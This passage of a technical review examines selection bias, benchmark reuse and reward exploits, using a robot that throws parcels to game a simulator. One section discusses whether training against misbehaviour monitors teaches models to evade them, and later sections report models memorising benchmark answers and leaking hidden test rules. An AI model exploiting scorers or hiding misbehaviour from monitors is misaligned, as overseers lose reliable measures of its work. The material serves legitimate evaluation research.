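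If *p* is zero, the best of any number of runs is free of exploits, because selection can only return a policy that training produced. This holds only while the set of possible configurations stays the same. A team that rewrites the reward, gives the robot an arm or trains for ten times as long is drawing from a new set, which has its own *p*. Wahi therefore distinguishes between selecting candidates from a fixed generator and repeatedly revising the generator against a fixed scorer, although most outer loops do both.

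A team can seldom be sure that *p* is zero. If it inspects 300 random policies and finds no exploit, *p* could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At that rate, the best of the next 300 would have a 95% chance of being an exploit.

### Measuring selection pressure

Researchers usually express the strength of selection as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the two distributions are those of the policy the team keeps and the policy from a single random run. Selection makes each policy more or less likely by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the policies that selection keeps.

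The calculation is short if no two policies tie. Let *u* be the share of single runs that score below a given policy. For a single run, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *k* runs, its probability density is *k* *u*^(*k*−1), which is therefore also the factor. The average of ln *u* among the kept policies is −1/*k*, so the divergence is

ln *k* + (*k* − 1) × (−1/*k*) = ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*

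This comes to 1.4 for 10 runs, 4.7 for 300 and 5.9 for 1,000. Because the growth is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in runs adds only about 2.3.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this expression is only an upper limit on the divergence when outcomes can repeat, although many papers give it as the exact value. For example, if there are two equally likely outcomes and one scores higher, selection can at most raise the better outcome's probability from 50% to 100%, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many draws are made. The formula is nearly exact when every outcome is so rare that the same one is unlikely to turn up twice, which is plausible for separately trained neural networks.

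The divergence does not indicate what selection favours. In the table above, choosing the best of 1,000 runs always gives a divergence of 5.9, but the chance of choosing an exploit ranges from 0.5% to 99% depending on the exploits' lead. Wahi constructs a case where the larger shift does less harm. Three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but a faulty scorer gives the second a point. One shift moves probability mostly to the first output and has a divergence of 0.280. Another raises the second output's probability from 33% to 40% and has a divergence of 0.013. Only this smaller shift increases the overrating.

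A small average can also hide a large change for rare policies. At *k* = 1,000, selection can make a very rare exploit nearly 1,000 times as likely as in a single run. Other measures are far more sensitive to selection. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) tabulates several, including the same divergence with the two distributions exchanged, whose limit is *k* − 1 − ln *k*, or 992 for 1,000 runs.

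The divergence gives only a weak guarantee. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors lie within a range of width *M*, selection can increase the average overrating by at most *M* times the square root of half the divergence. For a success rate that the scorer can only overstate, *M* is 100 percentage points. With 20 or more runs, the limit exceeds 100 points, so it excludes no possible increase.

Wachi and colleagues obtain a more useful limit by restricting selection with a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which gives much more weight to large increases in probability. A rule that keeps this divergence at 1 or below, such as picking at random from the top-scoring half, can raise a base rate of 0.5% to no more than 7.6%, however many candidates there are. However, the team often passes over the highest scorer, and the limit does not lower the base rate.

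### Why more episodes don't help

As the team runs more fresh episodes, all *k* measured scores approach their expected values. Policies that scored well by luck lose their advantage, but exploits keep their scores, as the parcel-throwing policy did. If an exploit has the highest expected score, the probability that the team selects it therefore approaches 1.

More testing can make the team more likely to choose the policy that exploits the simulator. Suppose policy A, which sometimes throws the parcel, has an expected simulator score of 84%, and policy B, which always carries it, has 82%. If the team runs each on 50 fresh episodes and splits ties evenly, A wins only about 60% of the time. With 5,000 episodes each, A wins more than 99% of the time, because the measured scores are then close enough to the expected scores that B rarely wins by luck.

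The same reasoning applies to any holdout that shares the flaw. Akhbari mentions AI research agents that found shortcuts in a dataset, such as always giving the most frequent answer, and these shortcuts worked equally well on the held-out part.

### The simulation optimisation bias

Robotics researchers have their own version of maximisation bias, for policies chosen on a limited sample of simulations. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimisation bias. They train policies in many versions of a simulator, each with randomly drawn masses, friction and other physical properties. Let *J*(θ) be the expected score of policy θ over all possible versions, and *Ĵ*(θ) its average score over the *n* versions in the sample. The bias is

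E[ max *Ĵ*(θ) ] − max *J*(θ)

where E means the average over all samples that the researchers might have drawn. The first term is the score that the best policy on the sample appears to have, and the second is the best score that any policy really has. The bias can't be negative:

1. On any sample, the highest *Ĵ* is at least as high as the *Ĵ* of any particular policy θ.
2. Average both sides over all samples. The right-hand side becomes *J*(θ), because a sample average is neither too high nor too low on average.
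3. This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest *J*. So the average of the highest *Ĵ* is at least the highest *J*.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, and the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average input.

For example, suppose floors are smooth or rough with equal probability. One policy scores 100 on smooth floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the reverse, so both have an expected score of 50. If the researchers sample one floor, the policy that does better on it scores 100, and the bias is 50 points. With two floors, the better policy scores 75 on average, and the bias is 25. With 100 floors, the bias is about 4. Muratore and colleagues prove in general that the average bias never increases as the sample grows.

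The bias is part of the sampling gap, because both terms in its definition are scores in the simulator. The chosen policy's average sampling gap is at least as large as the bias, because that policy's true score is usually somewhat below the best possible one. If every version of the simulator counts a thrown parcel as delivered, an unlimited sample brings the bias to zero, but throwing still scores well. Muratore and colleagues introduce the bias as a result of optimisers exploiting errors in the simulated physics, which sounds more like the validity gap. However, the bias covers the step to a physical robot only if, as they assume, reality is one more draw from the same distribution as the simulator versions. They also use an estimate of a related quantity to decide when to stop training.

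### Selecting on a separate test

A team could also test for exploits directly, for instance by watching the robot, and discard any policy that fails. In 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott argued against the view that repeated selection on a test should eventually defeat it just as training against it would. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about using detectors of bad behaviour in training, recounts his argument. It concerns misaligned AI models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, but it applies equally to exploits.

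Suppose 10% of a lab's training ideas yield an aligned model. The lab has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of these pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of these pass too. So if the lab picks training ideas at random and discards every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

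Now suppose the lab instead changes the training objective to penalise failing the test, and a small change to a misaligned model is enough to make it pass. Training will probably make that change, since the change removes the penalty without altering anything else. Nearly every model then passes, and the share of aligned ones stays at about 10%.

The 50% chance that the model is aligned doesn't depend on how many models the lab discards, because the lab stops at the first one that passes. If the lab instead chooses the best of *k* runs, each further run can raise the score needed to win. Suppose it collected ten models that passed and kept the one with the highest task score. If misaligned models always scored higher, the winner would be aligned only if all ten were, a chance of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Wachi and colleagues analyse this combination of filter and ranking.

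MacDermott accepts that the method is of little use when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, about 2% of those that pass are aligned.

A published reply disputes that keeping a test out of training is always better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are the odds before the test multiplied by how many times more likely aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test may make it less informative but raise the odds that a model is aligned in the first place. For example, if training made the test uninformative but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, then 60% of passing models would be aligned, which is better than MacDermott's 50%. This is a fair correction to a general rule, but it gives no reason to expect such a large improvement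 in any particular case.

According to the reply, the attempts may also not be independent, since the same people with the same ideas make all of them. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, in which case 20% of the lab's models are aligned, or hard, in which case none are. On average, 10% of the models are still aligned, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, the problem is probably hard, and the model that passes has only a 19% chance of being aligned.

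### Redesigning after a failure

The hypothetical lab in MacDermott's argument picks its next idea at random, whereas a real team looks at what failed and changes the training. MacDermott acknowledges this, but considers ordinary validation much closer to random trial than to training against the test. How well the argument applies to real teams depends on what their changes do.

Take 1,000 projects with the same base rate and test. On the first attempt 180 pass, of which 90 are aligned. The other 820 redesign their training until they pass. Let *g* be the share of these later passes that are truly aligned. The final share of aligned models is then

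(90 + 820*g*) / 1,000

Drawing new ideas at random gives *g* = 50% and MacDermott's result of 50%. The result rises to 75% if redesign usually removes the cause of the failure (*g* = 80%), and falls to 17% if it usually removes only the symptom that the test detects (*g* = 10%). Redesign can therefore be much better than random selection or nearly as bad as training against the test, even though no gradient comes from the test.

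In the parcel example, suppose the test flags any episode in which the parcel rises more than 30 centimetres above the robot. The team could change the scorer so that only a parcel on the robot's back counts, which removes the reason to throw. Or it could add a penalty for height, but policies may then learn to throw the parcel low across the floor. Policies pass the test after either change, so the team can't use the result to determine whether it has removed the reason to throw or only changed how policies throw. Detailed feedback from the test makes both kinds of change easier.

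*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* lists responses to detected misbehaviour, from fixing the flaw in the environment to penalising the behaviour. According to the paper, a simple penalty is quite likely to teach misbehaviour that is harder to detect. The paper also recommends keeping some tests out of training. A second test helps most if it fails in different circumstances from the first. For the parcel team, weighing the robot's load at the finish line would expose low throws as well as high ones, but a second height sensor would miss the same throws as the first.

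## Field studies of reused benchmarks

Researchers spent most of the 2010s scoring image classifiers on the same few test sets, and many tuned on them directly. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives well-known examples. PyTorch's official training example checks the model after every pass through the training data, using the same images as the reported score, and keeps the best version. The team behind the language model RoBERTa kept only the version that scored best on a benchmark's validation data, and reported results on the same data. If this kind of reuse had caused overfitting as fast as the majority-vote attack does, the published scores would have meant very little by the end of the decade. In 2019, two studies measured how far the published scores differed from performance on fresh data.

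### New tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and had paid online workers check them using the original instructions. They then ran a decade's worth of published models on the 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

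| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model in 2019 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best model in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

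Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could explain only a point or two of the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed, though. The best ImageNet model fell to third place, and AlexNet stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues found that each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, so models that scored higher on the old test had smaller drops. They therefore did not attribute the drops to adaptive reuse. Adaptive reuse should have caused a larger drop for a 2018 model than for a 2012 model, because the 2018 model's designers could draw on years of other people's test scores.

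The slope on CIFAR-10 is steep partly because a harder test takes fewer percentage points from a model that is nearly perfect. Recht and colleagues also convert accuracies into positions on a bell curve, which removes most of this effect. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and the random-features model both lose 0.45 standard deviations. The ImageNet models in the table lose between 0.31 and 0.36, and the best model loses the most, so the newest models could have overfit by perhaps a percentage point more than the others.

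Adaptive reuse might also have inflated every model's score by the same amount, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the slope can't rule this out. Results from older models make it unlikely. Arora and Zhang point out that methods older than the ImageNet test set, which couldn't have been designed around it, lost about as much accuracy as the rest. AlexNet, whose designers worked mainly with an earlier edition of the data, lost more points than the best model.

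Scores probably dropped because the new images were harder. The workers saw grids of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a named object, and Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who picked each picture. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool. The version with an average share of 73%, closest to the original test's 71%, gave the drop of about 12 points. With an average of 85% the drop was 3 points, and with 93% the models scored 2 points higher than on the original. A small change in how people filter the pictures can therefore move every score further than ten years of reuse seems to have moved it.

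Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop on the version matched to the original test to the matching itself. Recht and colleagues estimated the share of workers who would pick each picture from as few as ten workers, and the Flickr pool contained many doubtful pictures. A picture that seven of ten workers picked was therefore often a doubtful one whose true share was lower. This is maximisation bias again, in the choice of test images rather than of models. After new measurements and a correction for this bias, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. That remainder includes any inflation from adaptive reuse and the effects of any other differences between the two tests.

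### Kaggle's hidden scores

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided collecting new data by using Kaggle competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test examples into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after each submission, but they see the private score, which decides the winner, only when the competition ends. The two parts come from the same source, so if public scores are consistently higher, adaptive reuse is the likely cause. Blum and Hardt had found numerous complaints on Kaggle's forums about overfitting to the public part, which gave some reason to expect higher public scores.

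Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and looked most closely at the 34 scored by plain accuracy. In 29 of these, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. The other five had larger gaps and obvious defects. In one, the public and private parts were not a random split. Three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 examples. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was closer to seven.

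The results of one speech-recognition competition were far from the worst case. Entrants made 24,263 submissions, which were scored on a public part of the test set containing 3,171 examples. On a task with two labels, a majority-vote attack with that many queries would raise a score from 50% to about 99%. The real task had more labels and no single team made all the submissions, but even among the top tenth of entries, the public scores were not inflated and were about a point lower than the private ones.

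There were signs of mild overfitting elsewhere. In a competition run by the insurer Allstate, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public leaderboard than on the private one. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. In most of the largest competitions, improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top tenth of submissions, and they were least common among teams' first submissions. Adaptive reuse would produce this pattern. However, the calculation assumes that each submission has its own random split, but they all share one. Also, with 200,000 test examples, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance.

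They chose not to analyse changes in rank because small random differences reshuffle hundreds of nearly tied entries even if nobody has overfitted. But they concluded that overfitting had not changed which submissions were among the best. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, also found that public and private scores usually move in parallel, though the average gap was large in some competitions.

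Kaggle entrants have a good reason not to overfit because they know a hidden score decides the prize, while a team that reports its score on the same fifty episodes it tuned on has no such incentive. The Kaggle results also depend on large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and a robotics team's fifty episodes are too few by that standard, as were the test sets in the competitions they set aside as outliers.

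### Why there was so little overfitting

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be right.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that the models are too alike to overfit much. The union bound adds up each model's chance of a misleading score as if no two misleading scores ever occurred together. If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same images, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the other, so trying the second adds little risk. Among 66 ImageNet models, pairs were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 were right on 28% of the images and all were wrong on 5%.

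The standard bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before one of their scores on 50,000 images is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for the similarity between the models raises this limit to about a million. It rises to 100 million if the models also make independent mistakes on every image that isn't easy for all of them. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that it is not exactly true, but expect that the real pattern of shared mistakes would allow even more models.

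Automated search gave similar results. Twenty randomly chosen designs from one search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. With this much agreement, roughly ten times as many models could be tested on the same test set as the standard bound allows. It is less clear that this explanation extends to reinforcement learning, where two runs that differ only in their random seed may fail on different episodes.

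Feldman and colleagues proved that the number of possible labels also matters. When there are many labels, a random guess is seldom right, so its score gives little information about any one image. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for each number of labels. For real benchmarks, Feldman and colleagues recommend counting only the images that are hard to classify and the labels that remain plausible for them. They tested this by attacking ImageNet with progressively more prior information. Starting from an existing model's predictions barely improved the attack, concentrating on the images the model was least sure of improved it modestly, and considering only the model's top few labels for each image worked best.

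This can't be the whole explanation, because forty of the Kaggle competitions were scored by a measure normally used for two-label tasks, and they also showed little overfitting.

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, suggest that analysts forget earlier scores, whereas the majority-vote attack works only if the attacker remembers a thousand scores and combines them at the end. Zrnic and Hardt model an analyst as a state of knowledge that changes with each new score. For a forgetful analyst, any difference between two states shrinks by a factor λ < 1 at every step. Because knowledge is stored with finite precision, two analysts who differed only in what they saw long ago eventually reach the same state. Only the most recent scores can then influence the next query, and the information the analyst has taken from the holdout stays small.

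After *t* rounds of queries, the error in this model is of order √(*K* ln *t* / *n*) when each round asks for one number, with

*K* = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

*K* acts as the number of past rounds that still matter, up to a constant factor. It is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. They prove a similar result for analysts who anchor on early scores and give less and less weight to new ones.

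Nobody has tested this theory on researchers, and Arora and Zhang call it "ultimately untestable". It also seems a poor description of most engineering. The state has to include everything that affects the next attempt, including the current code, which preserves changes the team accepted months ago for reasons it has forgotten. An AI agent that rereads a log of every earlier score retains even more information about past attempts.

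Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Besides ResNet-152, they described a second ImageNet model, DenseNet-264, in as few as 362 bits. Its measured error was 5.29%, and the corresponding limit on its true error was 8.08%. A description counts only if the imagined referee can use it to reproduce the result from most random starting weights. That condition is easy to meet in image classification, but it would exclude many results in reinforcement learning. Bertran and colleagues have since tested the explanation directly with AI research agents.

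Recht and colleagues mention another possibility, that researchers respond only to clear improvements on the previous best, much as Blum and Hardt's Ladder leaderboard does by rule. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this gives less protection when a benchmark reports progress on several criteria that people can weight as they like. Over a middle range, the number of test examples required for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Simple attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks suggested that this is also a practical concern.

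### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a score for each language model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

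"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses simulation to estimate how much a developer gains on Chatbot Arena by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Its figures are inconsistent. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The paper also reports two real tests. The same model, submitted twice under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

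LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its simulation, which used identical models and real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena added that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. It also said that any company may test privately under a policy published in March 2024, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 new votes. An accompanying technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the larger estimates depend entirely on how much the simulated versions are assumed to differ. The best of twenty draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 points.

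Separating the sampling gap from the validity gap resolves much of this disagreement. Two copies of one model can differ in score only by luck, and the 17-point difference between them is about what the reported margins of roughly ±21 imply. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 copies corresponds to margins of about ±10, which is plausible with more votes. The sampling gap was therefore probably between 10 and 20 points for a company that tested dozens of versions, and fresh votes would remove it.

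Any further gain comes from versions that voters actually prefer, so collecting more votes would not remove it. The technical note regards this as a benefit, because helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is true if votes measure what people want from a model, but if voters also reward length or flattery, choosing the best of 27 versions favours those too. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that success on the Arena is a narrow skill. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but gains on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge.

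Nobody outside the companies knows the scores of the private versions, so how much Meta gained is unknown. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored the selective reporting. He argued that letting companies quietly withdraw their weaker results gives them a strong incentive to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information about how well the companies are doing.

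### Leaked test items

Developers train language models on text and code from much of the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. This leakage mostly did not affect CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It differs from adaptive reuse, in which only scores pass from the holdout to the search. When the test items themselves are in the training data, a single training run with no tuning can inflate the score. The argument that few bits from the holdout mean little overfitting does not apply to leakage, because it assumes that the training data are independent of the holdout.

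SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model completes a task if its fix passes tests that it can't see. The benchmark was a standard measure of coding ability until February 2026, when OpenAI, which had helped create it, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, neither of which is adaptive reuse.

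One problem was leakage. OpenAI used a model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

The other was that many of the hidden tests were wrong. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were not in the task description. For example, one imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Others checked for features that were not part of the task.

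About 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were so flawed that a model without inside knowledge would struggle to pass them. Such a model would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. A model that remembered the original repair, however, could pass the flawed tasks too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not mention. At that point, a higher score could reflect better memory rather than better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

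*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

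They then rescored the models on 20 benchmarks and counted every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This overstates the effect, since ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them. But the change in ranking contrasts with the results on the image benchmarks. Everyone who worked on ImageNet learned from the same published scores, so any inflation was spread fairly evenly. Leakage depends on what each developer put into its training data, so it can inflate one model's score much more than another's.

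The same study also rescored coding agents on MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and updates the hidden tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are as large as those on ImageNet and just as hard to interpret. The altered tasks may be more difficult, and there was no agent built before the original benchmark existed to serve as a comparison, as AlexNet did.

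Other evidence suggested more directly that Kimi had seen hidden tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and did not specify how high or low each voice could go. When the experimenters asked Kimi to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests enforced. When Kimi worked on tasks normally, its output included what appeared to be hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

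### Flaws that a new test inherits

Replacing SWE-bench Verified with 500 new bugs from the same projects, again using the projects' own tests, would have removed the benefit of memorised answers, at least until the new tasks leaked too. But many of the new tests would still have required function names that the task didn't mention, because that flaw came from how the benchmark was built. Comparing old and new scores would not have revealed the flaw, which OpenAI found by having engineers read the tests.

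The ImageNet and Kaggle studies can both detect a sampling gap, but they can't detect the exploitation of a flaw that both sets of test data share. Recht and colleagues tried to copy the original ImageNet procedure exactly, and Kaggle uses the same scorer for its public and private scores. If a Kaggle dataset accidentally included a column that gave away the answer, entrants who used it would do equally well on the public and private parts.

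These studies also offered few opportunities for exploits. An image classifier can only choose a label, which the scorer compares with a stored answer. A simulated robot can change the state that the scorer reads, for instance by throwing the parcel across the line, and a coding agent may be able to edit the tests. The lack of much overfitting in image classification is therefore weak evidence about how often *p*(*n*) rises for agents.

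## Experiments on whether tuned gains survive fresh tests

In a controlled experiment, researchers can save every version a search produces and score each one on examples or seeds the search never used. In most of the experiments below, the fresh tests come from the same source as the old ones and use the same scorer, so they measure the sampling gap and the harm it does. In experiments with AIRA₂, the evolutionary research system Akhbari describes, researchers also found faults in the scoring.

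### When tuning ends with a worse configuration

An inflated score does little damage if the search still picks the best configuration. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure the damage separately from the inflation. They follow the *incumbent*, the configuration with the best validation score so far. Each new incumbent has a higher validation score than the one it replaces, but its true performance may be lower. *Overtuning* is the loss that results:

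overtuning = best true performance of any incumbent so far − true performance of the current incumbent

Relative overtuning is this quantity divided by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration. At a value of 1, the search has lost everything it gained, and above 1 its final configuration is worse than the first.

Suppose the parcel team's successive incumbents score 62%, 72%, 86% and 92% on the fifty reused episodes, and their expected scores on fresh episodes are 60%, 70%, 85% and 84%. The last incumbent has a sampling gap of 8 points but an overtuning of only 1 point. Relative overtuning is 1/25, or 4%. If every score on the fifty episodes had been exactly 8 points too high, there would have been no overtuning, because the ranking would have been right.

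Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, mostly for classifiers and regression models on tables of data. Each run had validation scores and scores on a separate test set. They set aside the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by so small an improvement gives meaningless results. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement. About 10% ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

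One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs had some and over 15% ended worse than they began. The 10% figure excludes some runs, including some in which no incumbent beat the first configuration. Some of the mild cases are probably noise. Because the test sets are finite too, the best test score among several incumbents is a little too high, and the current incumbent will often seem to fall short of it.

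### What makes overtuning worse

One of the seven collections varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each across ten classification problems, four learning methods, three scoring measures and three dataset sizes. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these runs. In the model, the odds of overtuning doubled over the first 250 configurations and then hardly changed, which is consistent with how slowly luck raises the best of *k* scores as *k* grows. The odds were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear method.

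The sampling gap also depended on how the search computed its validation score. The simplest method, a single split, holds out a fifth of the data once. Cross-validation holds out each fifth in turn and averages the five scores, and repeated cross-validation does this five times with different divisions of the data. For the linear method on 500 examples, the model's estimated sampling gap in accuracy is about 3.0 points with a single split and 0.2 points with repeated cross-validation. For CatBoost, the estimates are 5.1 and 2.3 points.

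Even the larger figures are well below what independent chance errors would produce. If 500 configurations all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best score on 100 validation examples would be about 12 points too high. Configurations of one method make many of the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found for image classifiers, so most of the chance error in their scores is shared. The experimenters also retrained each configuration on all 500 examples before the final test, which narrows the gap a little further.

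Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the earlier scores and uses it to choose the next configuration, had slightly higher odds of overtuning than random search, but when overtuning occurred, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Schneider and colleagues also describe a 2025 comparison by Schröder and colleagues on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, yet its chosen configurations did slightly better on the test. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap that came from picking the highest score, but the part that came from the search adapting to its scores could persist.

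Another experiment shows even more clearly that the sampling gap is a poor guide to how far the chosen configuration falls short of the best one tried. Normally every configuration is scored on the same split of the data. If the search draws a new split for each one, the errors in their scores become more independent, so the winner's score is more inflated. When classifiers were scored on a single held-out fifth of the data by how well they ranked positive examples above negative ones, new splits widened the gap by 5.5 points, but the chosen configuration was about 0.6 points closer to the best one tried. A fixed split may favour the same mediocre configurations throughout a search, while new splits vary which configurations are favoured. The benefit did not hold generally, and across all settings new splits slightly increased overtuning.

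### Reinforcement learning with few seeds

Luck matters more in reinforcement learning, because results vary so much between random seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned a standard algorithm on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing up to a target height. The score is the number of steps this takes, so lower is better. Each search had a budget equal to ten full training runs. One search method tried configurations at random. The other, DEHB, is an evolutionary method that starts many configurations on short runs and continues only the best. The experimenters then ran the winning configurations on unseen seeds:

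| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, unseen seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, unseen seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

When DEHB tuned on one seed, the configurations it selected took nearly five times as many steps on unseen seeds as on the tuning seed. Tuning on three seeds removed most of this gap for random search, but more seeds did not help DEHB. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the tuning problem harder. On a second task, the configurations selected using ten seeds sometimes performed poorly even on those seeds.

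A new seed here means a new training run, so these gaps show that a configuration's success was partly due to a lucky run. The policy from that run might still do well on fresh episodes. The gaps are therefore a problem for a researcher who recommends the configuration to others, but acceptable to a team that intends to use the policy itself.

Tuning was still worthwhile. In larger experiments on three simulated robots and three video games, Eimer and colleagues gave each search method up to 64 training runs and tested the best settings it found on ten unseen seeds. DEHB's settings ranked above the published hand-tuned ones on average, although the published settings for the games had taken 810 runs to find. On one of the games, the best settings from another method did about five times worse on unseen seeds than on the tuning seeds. Comparing a new method's scores on tuning seeds with its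 rivals' scores on unseen seeds therefore gives the new method a large and spurious advantage.

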